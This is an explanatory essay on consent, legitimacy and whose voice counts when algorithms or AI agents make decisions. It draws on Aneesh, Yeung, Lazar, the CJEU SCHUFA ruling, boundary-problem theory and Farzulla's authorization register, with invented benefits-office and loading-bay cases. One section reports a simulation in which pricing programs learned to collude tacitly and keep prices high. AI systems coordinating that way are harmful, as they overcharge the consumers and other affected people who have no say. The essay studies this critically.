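# Consent and Stakeholder Voice When Algorithms or AI Agents Make Decisions

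## What algorithmic governance is and why it raises questions of consent

Algorithmic governance is the use of computational rules or models, by a state or a private body, to steer or decide people's affairs. Examples include a tax authority whose software selects returns for inspection, a video platform that blocks uploads matching a register of copyrighted works, and a ride-hailing company whose app assigns trips and rates drivers. Most people subject to these rules never agreed to them, and many could not say what they are.

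Governing people without their consent is not necessarily wrong. Parliaments, courts and tax offices also bind people who never agreed to their authority, and political philosophers have argued for centuries about when they may do so. But those arguments were developed for human institutions, and it is not obvious that they apply to a scoring model or a few AI systems that settle a matter among themselves. Stating the problem requires some history and a few precise terms.

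### From algocracy to algorithmic governance

*Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) traces the idea that technology governs people as far back as Socrates' worries about writing. The best-known modern form of the idea is the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law", meaning that software regulates what people do, alongside statutes, markets and social norms.

In 1999 and 2000, the sociologist A. Aneesh interviewed programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India. Indian companies were doing software-based work for American corporations, whose managers could not supervise it in person. In *Technologically Coded Authority* (2002), Aneesh argued that software increasingly kept this work in order, and he called the arrangement "algocracy", the rule of the algorithm. For example, a bank teller filling in a computer form cannot put the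 address where the phone number goes because the form will not accept it. In *Global Labor* (2009), he compared algocracy with two older ways of organising work, bureaucracy and the market. Bureaucracies use legal rules and markets use prices, while algocracies use program code.

The German sociologist Max Weber held that a bureaucracy rules because people accept its impersonal rules as valid. Aneesh concluded from cases like the teller's that code does not need that acceptance, because the teller has no other way to fill in the form and so has nothing to accept or refuse. This is a sharp observation about how power works, but the evidence is thin (about 50 formal interviews and as many informal ones, in a paper he presents as mainly theory). It also does not show that coded power is rightful. A locked door works without anyone's agreement too, and people can still ask who had the right to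 lock it. The philosopher John Danaher later took up the word "algocracy" to name a threat to legitimate public decision-making.

*Algocracy as Hypernudging*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates what changes when a machine enforces a rule. A state can forbid drunk driving, test drivers and punish offenders, or it can require every car to have a breathalyser lock that stops a drunk person from starting the engine. Under the first approach, someone who drives drunk to get an injured child to hospital can explain herself to a judge afterwards. The lock would prevent her from making the journey, and there would be no hearing at which she could argue that it should have been allowed.

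The legal scholar Karen Yeung counts much algorithmic decision-making as regulation by design. Her term for it is algorithmic regulation, which Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, defines as decision-making systems that continually collect data from whatever they regulate and use it to manage a risk or change behaviour in pursuit of a preset goal. Each system has to set a standard, monitor what happens and intervene. The standard can be fixed or adaptive, the monitoring can rest on past records or predictions, and the intervention can be automatic or a recommendation to a person, which gives eight possible forms. A speed camera that issues its own fines combines a fixed standard, past records and automatic execution. If a clerk has the final say over each fine, only the type of intervention changes, but drivers then have a person they can argue with.

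Yeung's definition excludes order that nobody intended. If newspapers all shorten their headlines because short ones do better in a platform's ranking, but no engineer intended this, it is not algorithmic regulation in her sense. Katzenbach and Ulbricht chose the word "governance" to include such cases. They define algorithmic governance as coordination between actors that is based on rules and incorporates particularly complex computer-based procedures. Their definition excludes purely occasional arrangements, because people cannot form expectations around them. It also excludes the governance *of* algorithms, meaning the laws and audits that bind the software.

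The distinction between "algorithmic regulation" and the wider term "algorithmic governance" is loose, as Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) acknowledge in *Algorithmic regulation*. They report an objection from Bellanova and de Goede, who studied security agencies' use of airline passenger and bank-transfer data, that a definition requiring a pre-specified goal fits that field badly because the goal is often uncertain and keeps shifting. Ulbricht and Yeung still keep the word "regulation", and one reason is that rule-givers often impose these rules unilaterally instead of negotiating them with the people who must follow them. That practice raises the question of consent, but "governance" is still the safer term for asking about it, because an unplanned order can bind the same people as an imposed one.

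### Advice, automatic effect, and agents that deal with each other

Who gets a chance to agree or object depends largely on how the software's output is used. In the mildest setting, it advises an official. Predictive policing mostly works this way, at least on paper. Software estimates where crime is likely, or which people may commit or suffer it, and officers decide how to respond. But Katzenbach and Ulbricht cite complaints from officers about how little discretion they had over where to patrol, and a concern that officers may lack the capacity to overrule a recommendation, in which case the software does more than advise.

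In other systems, the output takes effect automatically. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with works that rights-holders have registered. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, lets the rights-holder earn money from it, or leaves it alone, and no human routinely checks the result.

A security system's flag falls somewhere between advice and automatic effect. When the system flags a traveller for extra checks, an officer carries them out, so the system itself has not punished anyone, but the traveller has already lost time and peace of mind. Ulbricht and Yeung credit Bellanova and de Goede with identifying this middle ground. An automated decision system is usually defined as software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, and "largely" has to be read broadly to cover cases like this one.

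The remaining setting involves AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can act on the world, for example by buying, booking or sending messages. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents, often working for different people, whose actions jointly produce an outcome. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) calls search engines, marketplaces and messaging apps "algorithmic intermediaries", meaning go-betweens that actively reshape the relations between the people they connect. He thought that agents built on language models might come to stand between a person and every digital service, but that security problems could limit how far anyone relied on them. Companies now sell agents of this kind, and when both sides of a bargain use one, much of the dealing happens between the agents.

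People need some idea of what a rule is before they can agree or object to it, so Katzenbach and Ulbricht sort systems by transparency as well as automation. They call a system that leaves the decision to a human "autonomy-friendly" if it is transparent and "trust-based" if it is opaque. A system that executes its own decisions is "licensed" if it is transparent and "out-of-control" if it is opaque. The same system can be transparent to some people and opaque to others. Police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, developed their own predictive software, so they can see how it works, but the residents whose streets it ranks cannot. The police say criminals would game the system if it were made public. That is a real concern, but the secrecy means residents know very little about what they would be consenting to.

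Code can also expose rules. A scoring model needs a formula for judgments that a caseworker could make on a hunch, such as who will find a job. Katzenbach and Ulbricht point to Austria and Poland, where disputes over unemployment risk scores exposed previously hidden norms. They also note that some researchers see algorithmic governance as a chance to widen participation, because software can process far more input than a committee can. They are cautious about this view because participatory tools often remain hierarchical in practice.

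Systems of these kinds are common. In 2019, Katzenbach and Ulbricht listed welfare allocation, tax fraud, policing and border control among the areas where governments use scoring and prediction, and Ulbricht and Yeung observed that governments adopted digital tools faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. A Stanford University study found that 45% of the US federal agencies it examined had experimented with AI by 2020. A single system can also reach many people. ATLAS, software that the US Department of Homeland Security has used, scanned more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans and flagged about 124,000 of them for officers to review for possible loss of citizenship.

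### Agreeing, leaving, objecting

A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Someone who hires an estate agent to sell a flat is that agent's principal, and the term also applies when the agent is software. An *affected party* is anyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they have an agent or a vote in it. If a homeowner adds a storey that blocks the neighbours' afternoon sun, the neighbours are affected parties even though they never signed the building contract.

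*Consent* is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them, or accepts something that would otherwise not bind them. A patient who agrees to an operation turns what would have been an assault into treatment. Because consent is an act, a patient does not consent merely by lying still under anaesthetic.

People who were never asked for their consent, or who gave it and regret it, may still be able to leave or complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished these two responses to an organisation that lets people down. He called leaving *exit*, and complaining and trying to change the organisation from within *voice*. Parents who are unhappy with a school, for example, can move their child elsewhere or speak up at a parents' meeting. A credible threat to leave can make a complaint more effective, but when leaving is easy,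 the parents who would have complained most effectively can leave instead.

Voice is the ability to express a view or objection to those who decide. *Effective voice* is voice that can change the outcome. For example, a suggestion box that nobody opens gives people voice but not effective voice.

People who sign up freely can still have little power to leave (exit) or to object (voice). Ulbricht and Yeung summarise a study of Uber by Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht, which found that the app measures compliance so closely, under a constant threat of exclusion, that drivers can hardly deviate from its rules, even though the company stresses their autonomy. A driver can delete the app, but staying and resisting is much harder. If she depends on the income, continuing to drive is poor evidence that she agrees to the rules.

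*Legitimacy* has a descriptive and a normative sense, which people often confuse. A decider has descriptive legitimacy when people believe it has the right to decide, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* ties the descriptive sense to beliefs about political authority and names Weber as its influential theorist. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the normative standard to international agencies and local municipalities as well as states. A man in a high-visibility jacket who waves cars away from a street has descriptive legitimacy if every driver obeys him because they assume the council sent him, but he lacks normative legitimacy if it did not. A properly appointed traffic warden whom everyone on the street takes for an impostor has normative legitimacy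 without descriptive legitimacy. Surveys and experiments can measure people's beliefs, but they cannot by themselves settle who has the right to decide.

### A benefits office and a loading bay

Two invented cases put these distinctions to work.

A city's housing benefits office uses software bought from a contractor to compare each new claim with past cases and give it a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. Claims below 70 go straight to payment. At 70 or above, a caseworker opens the file and can pay, ask for documents or suspend the claim. One claimant, who has three part-time jobs and has moved twice in a year, scores 82 although she has done nothing wrong. The caseworker, who has sixty files to clear that day, sees the score, suspends the claim and sends her a letter that does not mention it.

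The software only advises the caseworker on claimants who score 70 or above, but its output takes effect automatically for everyone below 70. If the office later lets the system suspend payments at 70 or above without waiting for a caseworker, high scorers also lose the caseworker's review, even though the model has not changed. In either version, the claimant has no exit option because she cannot take her claim to a competing benefits office.

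The other case involves no official. A bakery, a pharmacy and a furniture shop share a loading bay with room for one lorry. Each shop has an AI agent that arranges its deliveries. A scheduling agent, run by the building's management company, collects the requests, proposes swaps and issues the timetable. The bakery's owner has told her agent to get the flour in before opening and to keep costs down. The haulier charges least for early runs, and the other shops' agents give up the early slots in return for afternoon ones. Within seconds, the scheduling agent issues a timetable that puts a lorry in the bay at five every morning. Each shop gets something it asked for. The lorry's reversing alarm wakes the residents of the flats above, who have no agent and received no message.

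It can be hard to say who made a decision and whom it affects. At the benefits office, the caseworker, the manager who chose 70 and the contractor who built the model might each count as the decision-maker, among others. At the loading bay it is hard to name even one, since each shop's agent only made offers and the scheduling agent only combined them. The benefits decision affects the claimant and perhaps the landlord, who will not get his rent. The loading bay schedule affects the residents, though the alarm may not wake all of them.

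It is no easier to say who agreed. The claimant signed an application form whose small print may have mentioned data checks. The bakery's owner agreed to use an agent but never saw the five o'clock slot before it was fixed. To object, the claimant has a telephone number on a letter, while the residents would first have to find out that a scheduling agent exists and who runs it.

The remaining question is what gives anyone the right to bind them to these decisions. Lazar thinks that algorithmic power over people can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by someone with the authority to use it. Catching fraud is a justified end, so the benefits office may meet the first condition and still have to show the claimant that it meets the other two. The management company has authority over a loading bay, but that authority may not extend to decisions that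 affect the residents' sleep, and nobody had to consider whether it did before the timetable went out.

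## Who made the decision: finding the decider in an automated process

If the benefits claimant calls the number on her letter and asks who stopped her money, the caseworker, the contractor and the manager who chose 70 can each honestly name one of the others, so she still won't know whom to argue with.

The *decision locus* is the person, procedure or piece of code that selects the outcome at a given stage. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026), a working paper on authorization and coordination among multiple agents, treats the locus as a fact about control. If an outcome is selected, some procedure selected it, whether or not that procedure had any right to. For example, a burglar who picks which paintings to take is the locus of that choice.

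People consent to particular parties doing particular things, so we have to find out who or what makes a decision before we can ask whether anyone consented to it. A tenant who agrees to let in the landlord's plumber has not agreed to let in someone else. If the claimant agreed that a caseworker could examine her claim, but in practice the score determines the outcome, she agreed to a step that changes nothing. Her silence doesn't show that she agreed to this use of the score, just as an Uber driver's silence doesn't show agreement when the driver needs the income.

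Farzulla's test is to ask which change would have altered the outcome, with the rest of the process held fixed. The claimant would have been paid if their score had been 65 instead of 82, or if the threshold had been 85 instead of 70. Replacing the caseworker with a colleague who had the same sixty files might have changed nothing. Tests of this kind have a familiar weakness. If a committee votes five to nothing, changing any single vote would not alter the result, yet the committee plainly decided.

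It can therefore help to ask how often a party's input would change the outcome, as Farzulla does for group decisions. Suppose caseworkers had suspended 980 of the last thousand claims that scored 70 or above. They might mostly be following the score, or the score might just be very accurate. Showing caseworkers the same files with different scores would help distinguish these explanations.

### Seven stages and a register

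Earlier steps can fix an outcome long before anyone selects it. Farzulla lists seven stages to examine: forming the agenda, drawing up the options, selecting among them, carrying out the choice, monitoring, appeal, and revision. A restaurant guest selects the soup, for example, but the cook has already decided which dishes are on the menu.

Farzulla proposes a register with a row for each stage that matters. Each row records who controls the stage, who authorized that control, what the authorization covers, and when it ends. It also records who is affected and how heavily, what share of them had to agree (all of them, under Farzulla's own principle), and what remedy exists if somebody refuses or a controller exceeds their authority.

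Filling in the main columns for the benefits score requires a few more invented details. Suppose the city council voted for two years of fraud checks, and the head of the benefits office then hired the contractor.

| Stage | What gets settled | Who controls it | Who authorized that, for what and until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Whether to check claims for fraud at all | City council | Voters, for matters within the council's powers, until the next election |
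| Option set | What can happen to a claim: payment, a request for documents or suspension | Head of the benefits office | Council vote, for fraud checks, two years |
| Selection below 70 | Payment without review | Contractor through the model, manager through the threshold | Contract for supplying a model, two years; no record for the threshold |
| Selection at 70 or above | Which of the three options the claim gets | Caseworker, under the influence of the score | Employment contract, for deciding claims, while she holds the post |
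| Execution | Whether the money actually goes out | Payments department | Standing order to follow the office's decisions, no end date |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone notices sound claims among the suspended ones | Contractor, reporting on its own model | Contract, two years |
| Appeal | Whether payment resumes | A second caseworker, who cannot change the score | Benefits law, until parliament changes it |
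| Revision | Whether the model or the threshold changes | Contractor for the model, manager for the threshold | No record |

The gaps in authorization are the useful part. Nobody authorized the manager to set the threshold, although moving it by fifteen points would have spared the claimant. On Farzulla's account, the council's vote did not authorize the manager either, because permission at one stage does not carry over to the next without an explicit delegation.

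Farzulla separates three kinds of failure, which need different repairs. In a *classification failure*, the decision did not meet the declared rule, as when the council's standing orders require a two-thirds vote and only 60% voted for the fraud checks. In a *measurement failure*, nobody can establish the facts, such as whether the claimant ever saw the small print about data checks. In a *scope failure*, someone uses a genuine authorization beyond its limits. If the office still runs the software in the third year, the council's vote no longer covers that use. A new vote could authorize future use, but it could not retroactively authorize the months the office ran the software without authorization.

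Farzulla wants auditors to report the result for each stage, with no overall score. This stops a sound appeal procedure from hiding an unauthorized threshold, but it leaves the claimant without an overall verdict. The register is also untested. The paper records no real acts of authorization, and its experiments test a separate formula for friction between agents, which did worse than a rival model. Two careful auditors might also divide the stages differently. One might count the threshold as part of the option set, since it determines which claims a caseworker can suspend, but both would find the authorization missing.

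### When "the market decided"

A *concentrated* locus is one person or office with the final say, such as a head teacher who decides on an expulsion. The obvious things to check are how she got the job and who can remove her. In a *distributed* locus, several parties decide together, as in a vote. Even when their votes are equal, whoever words the motion may have more influence than the rest.

An *encoded* locus sits in a protocol, a model or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that executes automatically once its conditions are met). The code applies a division of power that someone chose earlier, so an auditor has to find out who chose it, who can change it, who could have refused it and what happens in cases its designers did not foresee. Code that cannot be changed still has a decider, but it constrains later controllers and makes permission harder to withdraw.

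When people say that the market, chance or an algorithm decided something, they can be right about the last step. A school that allots its last ten places by lottery does leave the choice among the children to chance, but someone decided to hold the lottery and which children to include. Market outcomes likewise follow from rules on property, bidding and enforcement. Farzulla therefore looks for authorization at the level where people adopted and now maintain those rules.

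This helps with the loading bay, where it was hard to name a decider. The management company set up a scheduling agent that accepts requests only from the shops. The company is therefore the decider responsible for leaving the residents out, even if no one there ever heard of the five o'clock lorry.

The argument is weaker for something like a whole country's housing market, whose rules grew out of centuries of statutes, court rulings and habit. Nobody could name the moment when those rules were chosen, and it is hard to identify who chose them. Parliament can still change many of them, so there is an identifiable decider for revisions.

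### A veto that lasts ten minutes

Suppose the benefits office automates suspensions at 70 or above, but each suspension takes effect after ten minutes unless a caseworker stops it. The written rule gives her a veto over every suspension. If her sixty files arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, which may be enough time to use the veto well. If the system releases all sixty at nine o'clock, she has ten seconds for each. The locus has then in effect moved to the default, although the written rule is the same.

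Farzulla argues that a formal veto may add little effective voice if nobody can use it before an automated deadline. He includes both the designer of a default and the rule on what silence means in the locus of the decision, because they determine the outcome when nobody acts. The register should therefore include whoever set the ten-minute deadline and whoever decided to release the files in one batch.

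A caseworker needs reasons as well as time. If she sees only "82", she could have an hour and still have nothing to judge by. The office could test whether she can catch mistakes by mixing in files that senior staff already know to be sound and counting how many of those suspensions she stops in time. It could also reverse the default, so that payment goes out unless she suspends it. She would be just as busy, but if she were late, the office would bear the loss instead of the claimant.

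### The SCHUFA score

Identifying the decider becomes a legal problem when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

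If only the lender had decided, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, would not have applied to SCHUFA. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires such a decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents.

The CJEU held that it did apply. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. When a score plays that determining role, producing it is itself a decision. The CJEU also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain the logic behind it, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

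The bank can also be a decider, because decisions can be made at two points in the chain, in the agency's scoring and in the bank's policy of refusing people who score below a certain level. Changing either might have got the applicant her loan.

Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same credit score can be a decision at one bank and not at another, because one may refuse everyone below a cut-off while the other treats the score as one factor among several. This is awkward because some of a credit agency's duties to inform people apply before it processes their data, when it cannot know how buyers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would no longer depend on the score's actual influence, since even a score that the lender ignored would count as a decision.

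Applicants also had trouble proving what went on inside the bank. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, describes how banks and SCHUFA referred rejected customers to each other. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made the proof easier on 21 October 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). If someone shows that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company turned her down around that time, courts now presume that the score was decisive. The presumption can be wrong, since the company may have thought her income too low, but she no longer has to obtain its internal files. The court rejected a general right to explanations for people who have suffered no adverse decision.

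Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, warns that the European Commission wants to move away from the article's general ban. In June 2026, the law firm Noerr (2026) reported that the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, differed substantially over the wider reform.

### A price without an agreement

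Imagine two petrol stations facing each other on a country road. Each owner buys pricing software and tells it only to earn as much as possible. Both owners pay €1.60 a litre for petrol. Drivers buy 1,000 litres a day in total, all from the cheaper station, or half from each if the prices are equal.

At €1.90, each station earns 30 cents a litre on 500 litres a day, or €150. A station that drops to €1.80 gets all the customers and earns €200 that day. If its rival matches the cut the next day, both then earn €100 a day. After three days, the station that cut its price has earned €400 instead of €450. Software that tries out prices for long enough can learn this pattern, and both stations may stay at €1.90 even though the owners have never spoken.

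The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues found this kind of behaviour in a simulation (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Simple learning programs that could not communicate came to charge more than the competitive price, and responded to price cuts with temporary price wars. A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

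Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement, or at least some contact, between sellers, and the two owners had neither. The decision still has a locus. The two programs share the selection, since each price depends on the other, and the owners control other stages. Each owner chose to hand over pricing, could have capped the price and can switch the software off. An owner who notices that his margin has doubled and leaves the program running has decided not to revise the pricing, even if he never chose to collude.

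Drivers who fill up consent to pay €1.90 a litre for that tank, but they had no part in deciding how the stations set their prices. Farzulla notes that someone who picks the less harmful of two imposed options may authorize that pick without authorizing the earlier exclusion of other options.

### Power over the options

Whoever sets the options before others choose has much of the control in these cases, and Lazar builds his account of algorithmic power around this kind of control. He contrasts *extrinsic power*, which limits people from outside, with *intermediary power*, which forms part of the relationship between people and so determines what they can do within it. A law against groping is extrinsic, because people can break it and risk a penalty. Meta's virtual world Horizons exercises intermediary power when its personal boundary stops one avatar from getting too close to another.

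Intermediaries have long existed, and Lazar's examples include brokers, matchmakers and Shakespeare's Iago. A matchmaker can adapt to each client but can serve only a few people, while a language shapes how millions deal with each other but can't be changed at will. The software of a large platform has both the reach of a language and the flexibility of a matchmaker, since a company can tailor it to each user and change it for billions at once.

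Lazar thinks this makes responsibility easier to assign than for most social structures, because a particular organisation could act differently. But some systems make decisions that their designers cannot foresee or control. He holds that such a system itself exercises power, as when a language model interprets the loosely worded principles its developer trained it on. He does not conclude from this that the system is morally responsible.

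Lazar uses the term *pre-emptive governance* for governing people through the options available to them. It includes removing options, creating new ones and steering each person with prompts that adjust to their past behaviour. To isolate it, he imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible, so nobody needs to obey a law. The inhabitants could still ask what gives the designers the right to choose what is possible, so Lazar concludes that a theory of authority has to cover more than commands and penalties. His account fits the scheduling agent better than the benefits score, because he does not count a tool as an intermediary if it only informs an official's decision.

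Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that these design choices are a form of governing but objects to starting with whoever holds power. Power can be diffuse, so that many people's actions combine to leave a group exploited or powerless although no one in particular governs it. Someone looking for the person in charge may then find nobody and miss the injustice. Drawing on political philosophers such as Iris Marion Young, she would start with the people governed, ask what options they need to avoid oppression, and demand a justification for any limit on those options.

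She also doubts that pre-emption sets software apart from law. American women could not get credit in their own name until 1974, and no threat of punishment was needed to stop them, because the option did not exist. Marriage and credit records exist only where institutions recognise them, so institutions can block them, online or off, by withholding recognition. General abilities such as speech are much harder to block selectively. During the Chinese protests of 2022, people got past online filters by posting walls of text that repeated the characters for "good" and "yes".

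The residents above the loading bay are a good case for Jørgensen's starting point. Someone studying only the agents' negotiation could miss that anyone lives upstairs. Starting with the residents leads to asking why they have no way to object to a lorry at five in the morning, and then who could change the timetable. The search for a power-holder is still necessary, because a complaint has to go to somebody. Where power is diffuse, there may be nobody to list under selection in the register, and the people affected would have to look for whoever controls revision.

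## Who must be asked: affected parties, stakes and thresholds

To consult people before fixing the timetable, the management company would need a list of whom to ask. The shops are easy to list because each has an agent. Whether the residents belong on the list is a small example of what political theorists call the *boundary problem*, the question of who should take part in which decisions. Most of the literature is about states and elections, but the question also comes up in a firm, a family or a block of flats.

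A fair vote can be worthless if the wrong people are asked. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) imagines that the US government wants to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and holds a referendum on where to conduct them. The options are the Nevada desert, where the fallout would kill and injure Americans, and an area near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. The Americans choose the border. Even if officials count every ballot correctly, the Mexicans exposed to the fallout have no vote.

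### Affected or subjected

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while the *all-subjected principle* holds that the say should go to those whom the decision binds. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, calls these the front-runners for solving the boundary problem, ahead of the view that people who share a nationality or a culture should have the say.

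The choice between them matters for the loading bay. The timetable requires the shops to keep to their slots but requires nothing of the residents, so the all-subjected principle would leave the residents off the list. Many decisions made by software also affect people without requiring them to do anything. For example, a ranking or a price changes what people can get.

The narrower principle still has some merit. If a second bakery opened across the road from the first, the first would lose customers, but few people think the first bakery's owner should get a vote on the opening. Being made worse off is a different complaint from being told what to do. Defenders of the all-affected principle have to say that only some interests count. Arrhenius restricts it to people who are "relevantly" affected, though he only sketches what that means.

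He also gives two counterexamples to the rival view. Swedish laws on nuclear plants don't bind anyone in Copenhagen, but the city is just across the water from plants on Sweden's south coast, and the Danes would reasonably like a say in how Sweden maintains those plants. South African law binds him for the week he spends there each year, but he doubts that this should give him a vote.

The all-subjected principle does not keep electorates small either. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the political theorist Robert Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Under the principle, people everywhere should then have a say in those laws. Goodin thinks that voting by territory once made sense because neighbours dealt with each other more often, more deeply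 and over more matters than strangers did, but that distance is no longer a good guide to these things. Distance still helps identify who is affected by a lorry under a bedroom window, but it is much less useful for a credit score or a video platform.

In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle. This makes sense, because being bound by a rule is one way of being affected by it. The benefits claimant and her landlord then both count as affected parties.

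The wider principle is hard to limit, though, because whom a decision affects depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. It seems safest to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which for a powerful state might be nearly all of humanity. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), endorsed the principle despite this apparent implication. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that only such an expansive reading is coherent, but objects that nobody can then use the principle to draw boundaries, its original purpose.

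### A vote can't settle who votes

The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised a different difficulty with the all-affected principle in 1983. Before the people affected by a decision can vote on it, someone has to decide who they are. If that decision must also be democratic, the people it affects should make it, and someone first has to decide who those people are. Each decision requires an earlier one without end, so Whelan concluded that the principle is logically impossible to satisfy.

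Arrhenius replies that nobody needs to vote on who is affected. The answer depends on what the decision would do to people and which interests matter, and it can be true or false whatever anyone thinks. He compares utilitarians, who want to maximise well-being but have never proposed choosing a definition of it by asking which one would maximise it. He also notes that the regress would stop once everybody was included.

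Another objection is that each decision would need its own electorate, which is unworkable in practice. Arrhenius distinguishes a *normative ideal*, the goal by which people judge their institutions, from a *decision method*, a procedure they can follow. Even if the all-affected principle is useless as a method, people can still use it to judge which of two workable procedures comes closer to the ideal. For example, only the city's residents could vote in the referendum on Stockholm's congestion tax. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?* notes that many people living just outside the city may have been the most affected. A regional vote would still have excluded some affected drivers, but it would have come closer to the ideal.

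This reply shows that the question has an answer, but not who decides it when people disagree. The management company may honestly believe that the alarm wakes nobody. Whoever writes the list has power over the result, so the decision register should record who wrote it and who authorized them.

It may be easier to change what is being decided than to change who must be asked. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that the literature has focused too much on who decides, and that this question must be settled together with where and to whom a decision applies and which issues are on the agenda. If the building banned deliveries before seven, the shops could probably divide up the remaining slots without consulting anyone upstairs.

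### Influence in proportion to stakes

Another way to deal with a very long list of affected parties is to give most of them very little weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) proposes that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests, which include health and freedom as well as money. Feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to create a stake. On this principle, "one person, one vote" applies when stakes are about equal, as they plausibly are in a national election.

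*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that equal votes can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because they put people at the mercy of others who have little to lose. It also argues that votes proportional to stakes give people more control over their own lives. In its example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who is for it, and slightly to the other two, who are against it. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one. With proportional votes, all three pass, and each person gets their way on the decision that affects them most.

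Brighouse and Fleurbaey add a small theorem. Each option has a score for how well it serves each person, and the weight of a person's vote between two options is the difference between those options' scores for that person. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weights for an option minus the weights against it equal its total score minus the other option's. The option with the higher total therefore always wins. This also rules out the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority voting, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's total can't be both higher and lower than C's.

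The theorem allows extra weight for people who are badly off if the scores are first transformed with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. With the square root, a rise from 0 to 1 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 121.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials knew the stakes this precisely, people would still need to vote, because a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, not which option they want. For example, a resident who gets home from a night shift at six might be glad of the early bread.

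A more serious worry is that rich people, who own things in many places, would have a stake in everything. Angell and Huseby answer that poorer people also have interests in these decisions, such as housing or a clean environment, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence in total than some poor people. The size of that gap would depend on how stakes were measured, and if an office measured them in money, the worry would be justified.

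Angell and Huseby discuss a rival scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. This limits the landowner's influence, but it is hard on a tenant who faces an eviction, a school closure and a benefits cut in the same year, because she has to spread the same total as everyone else over all three.

### The authorization rule

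Farzulla uses stakes to test whether a decision is authorized. The test depends on *q*, the consenting share of stakes:

*q* = total stakes of the parties who consent ÷ total stakes of all affected parties

A decision is authorized if *q* meets or exceeds a threshold, *θ* (theta), which is above 0 and at most 1. Farzulla's Axiom of Consent sets *θ* at 1, so that no commitment binds anyone who did not authorize it. Farzulla treats majority and two-thirds rules, which use lower thresholds, as relaxations of the axiom, so a body that uses one shouldn't claim to have everyone's consent.

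Suppose the management company puts the early-morning deliveries to a vote, and the shop owners vote in person. All three owners agree to the deliveries, but the residents, treated here as one party, do not. The stakes and influences below are invented.

| Party | Stake | Consents? | Influence | Stake × influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 40 | Yes | 0.6 | 24 |
| Pharmacy | 25 | Yes | 0.3 | 7.5 |
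| Furniture shop | 15 | Yes | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Residents | 20 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 33 |

The consenting parties hold 80 of the 100 points, so *q* is 0.80, which passes a two-thirds rule but fails unanimity. If the company leaves the residents out, *q* is 80 ÷ 80, or 1, and the vote looks unanimous even though the residents still haven't consented. If the residents' stake is really 60 points instead of 20, *q* is 80 ÷ 140, or about 0.57, which is a majority but fails the two-thirds rule.

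Because the result depends on disputable numbers, Farzulla recommends calculating the margin, *q* minus *θ*, for every defensible set of stakes. If the margin is positive for some sets and negative for others, the auditor should report that the question is open. Here, the margin over two-thirds falls from 0.13 to −0.10 as the residents' stake rises from 20 to 60, reaching zero at 40. The auditor therefore doesn't need an exact figure for lost sleep and only has to judge whether the residents' stake is more than half of the shops' combined stake.

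Under unanimity, the size of each party's stake doesn't matter, because a party with a stake of 1 can block the decision just as well as a party with 60. The only error that matters is misjudging whether someone has a stake at all. Farzulla would therefore identify the affected parties in advance, by looking at who will be exposed to the consequences, rather than wait to see who complains.

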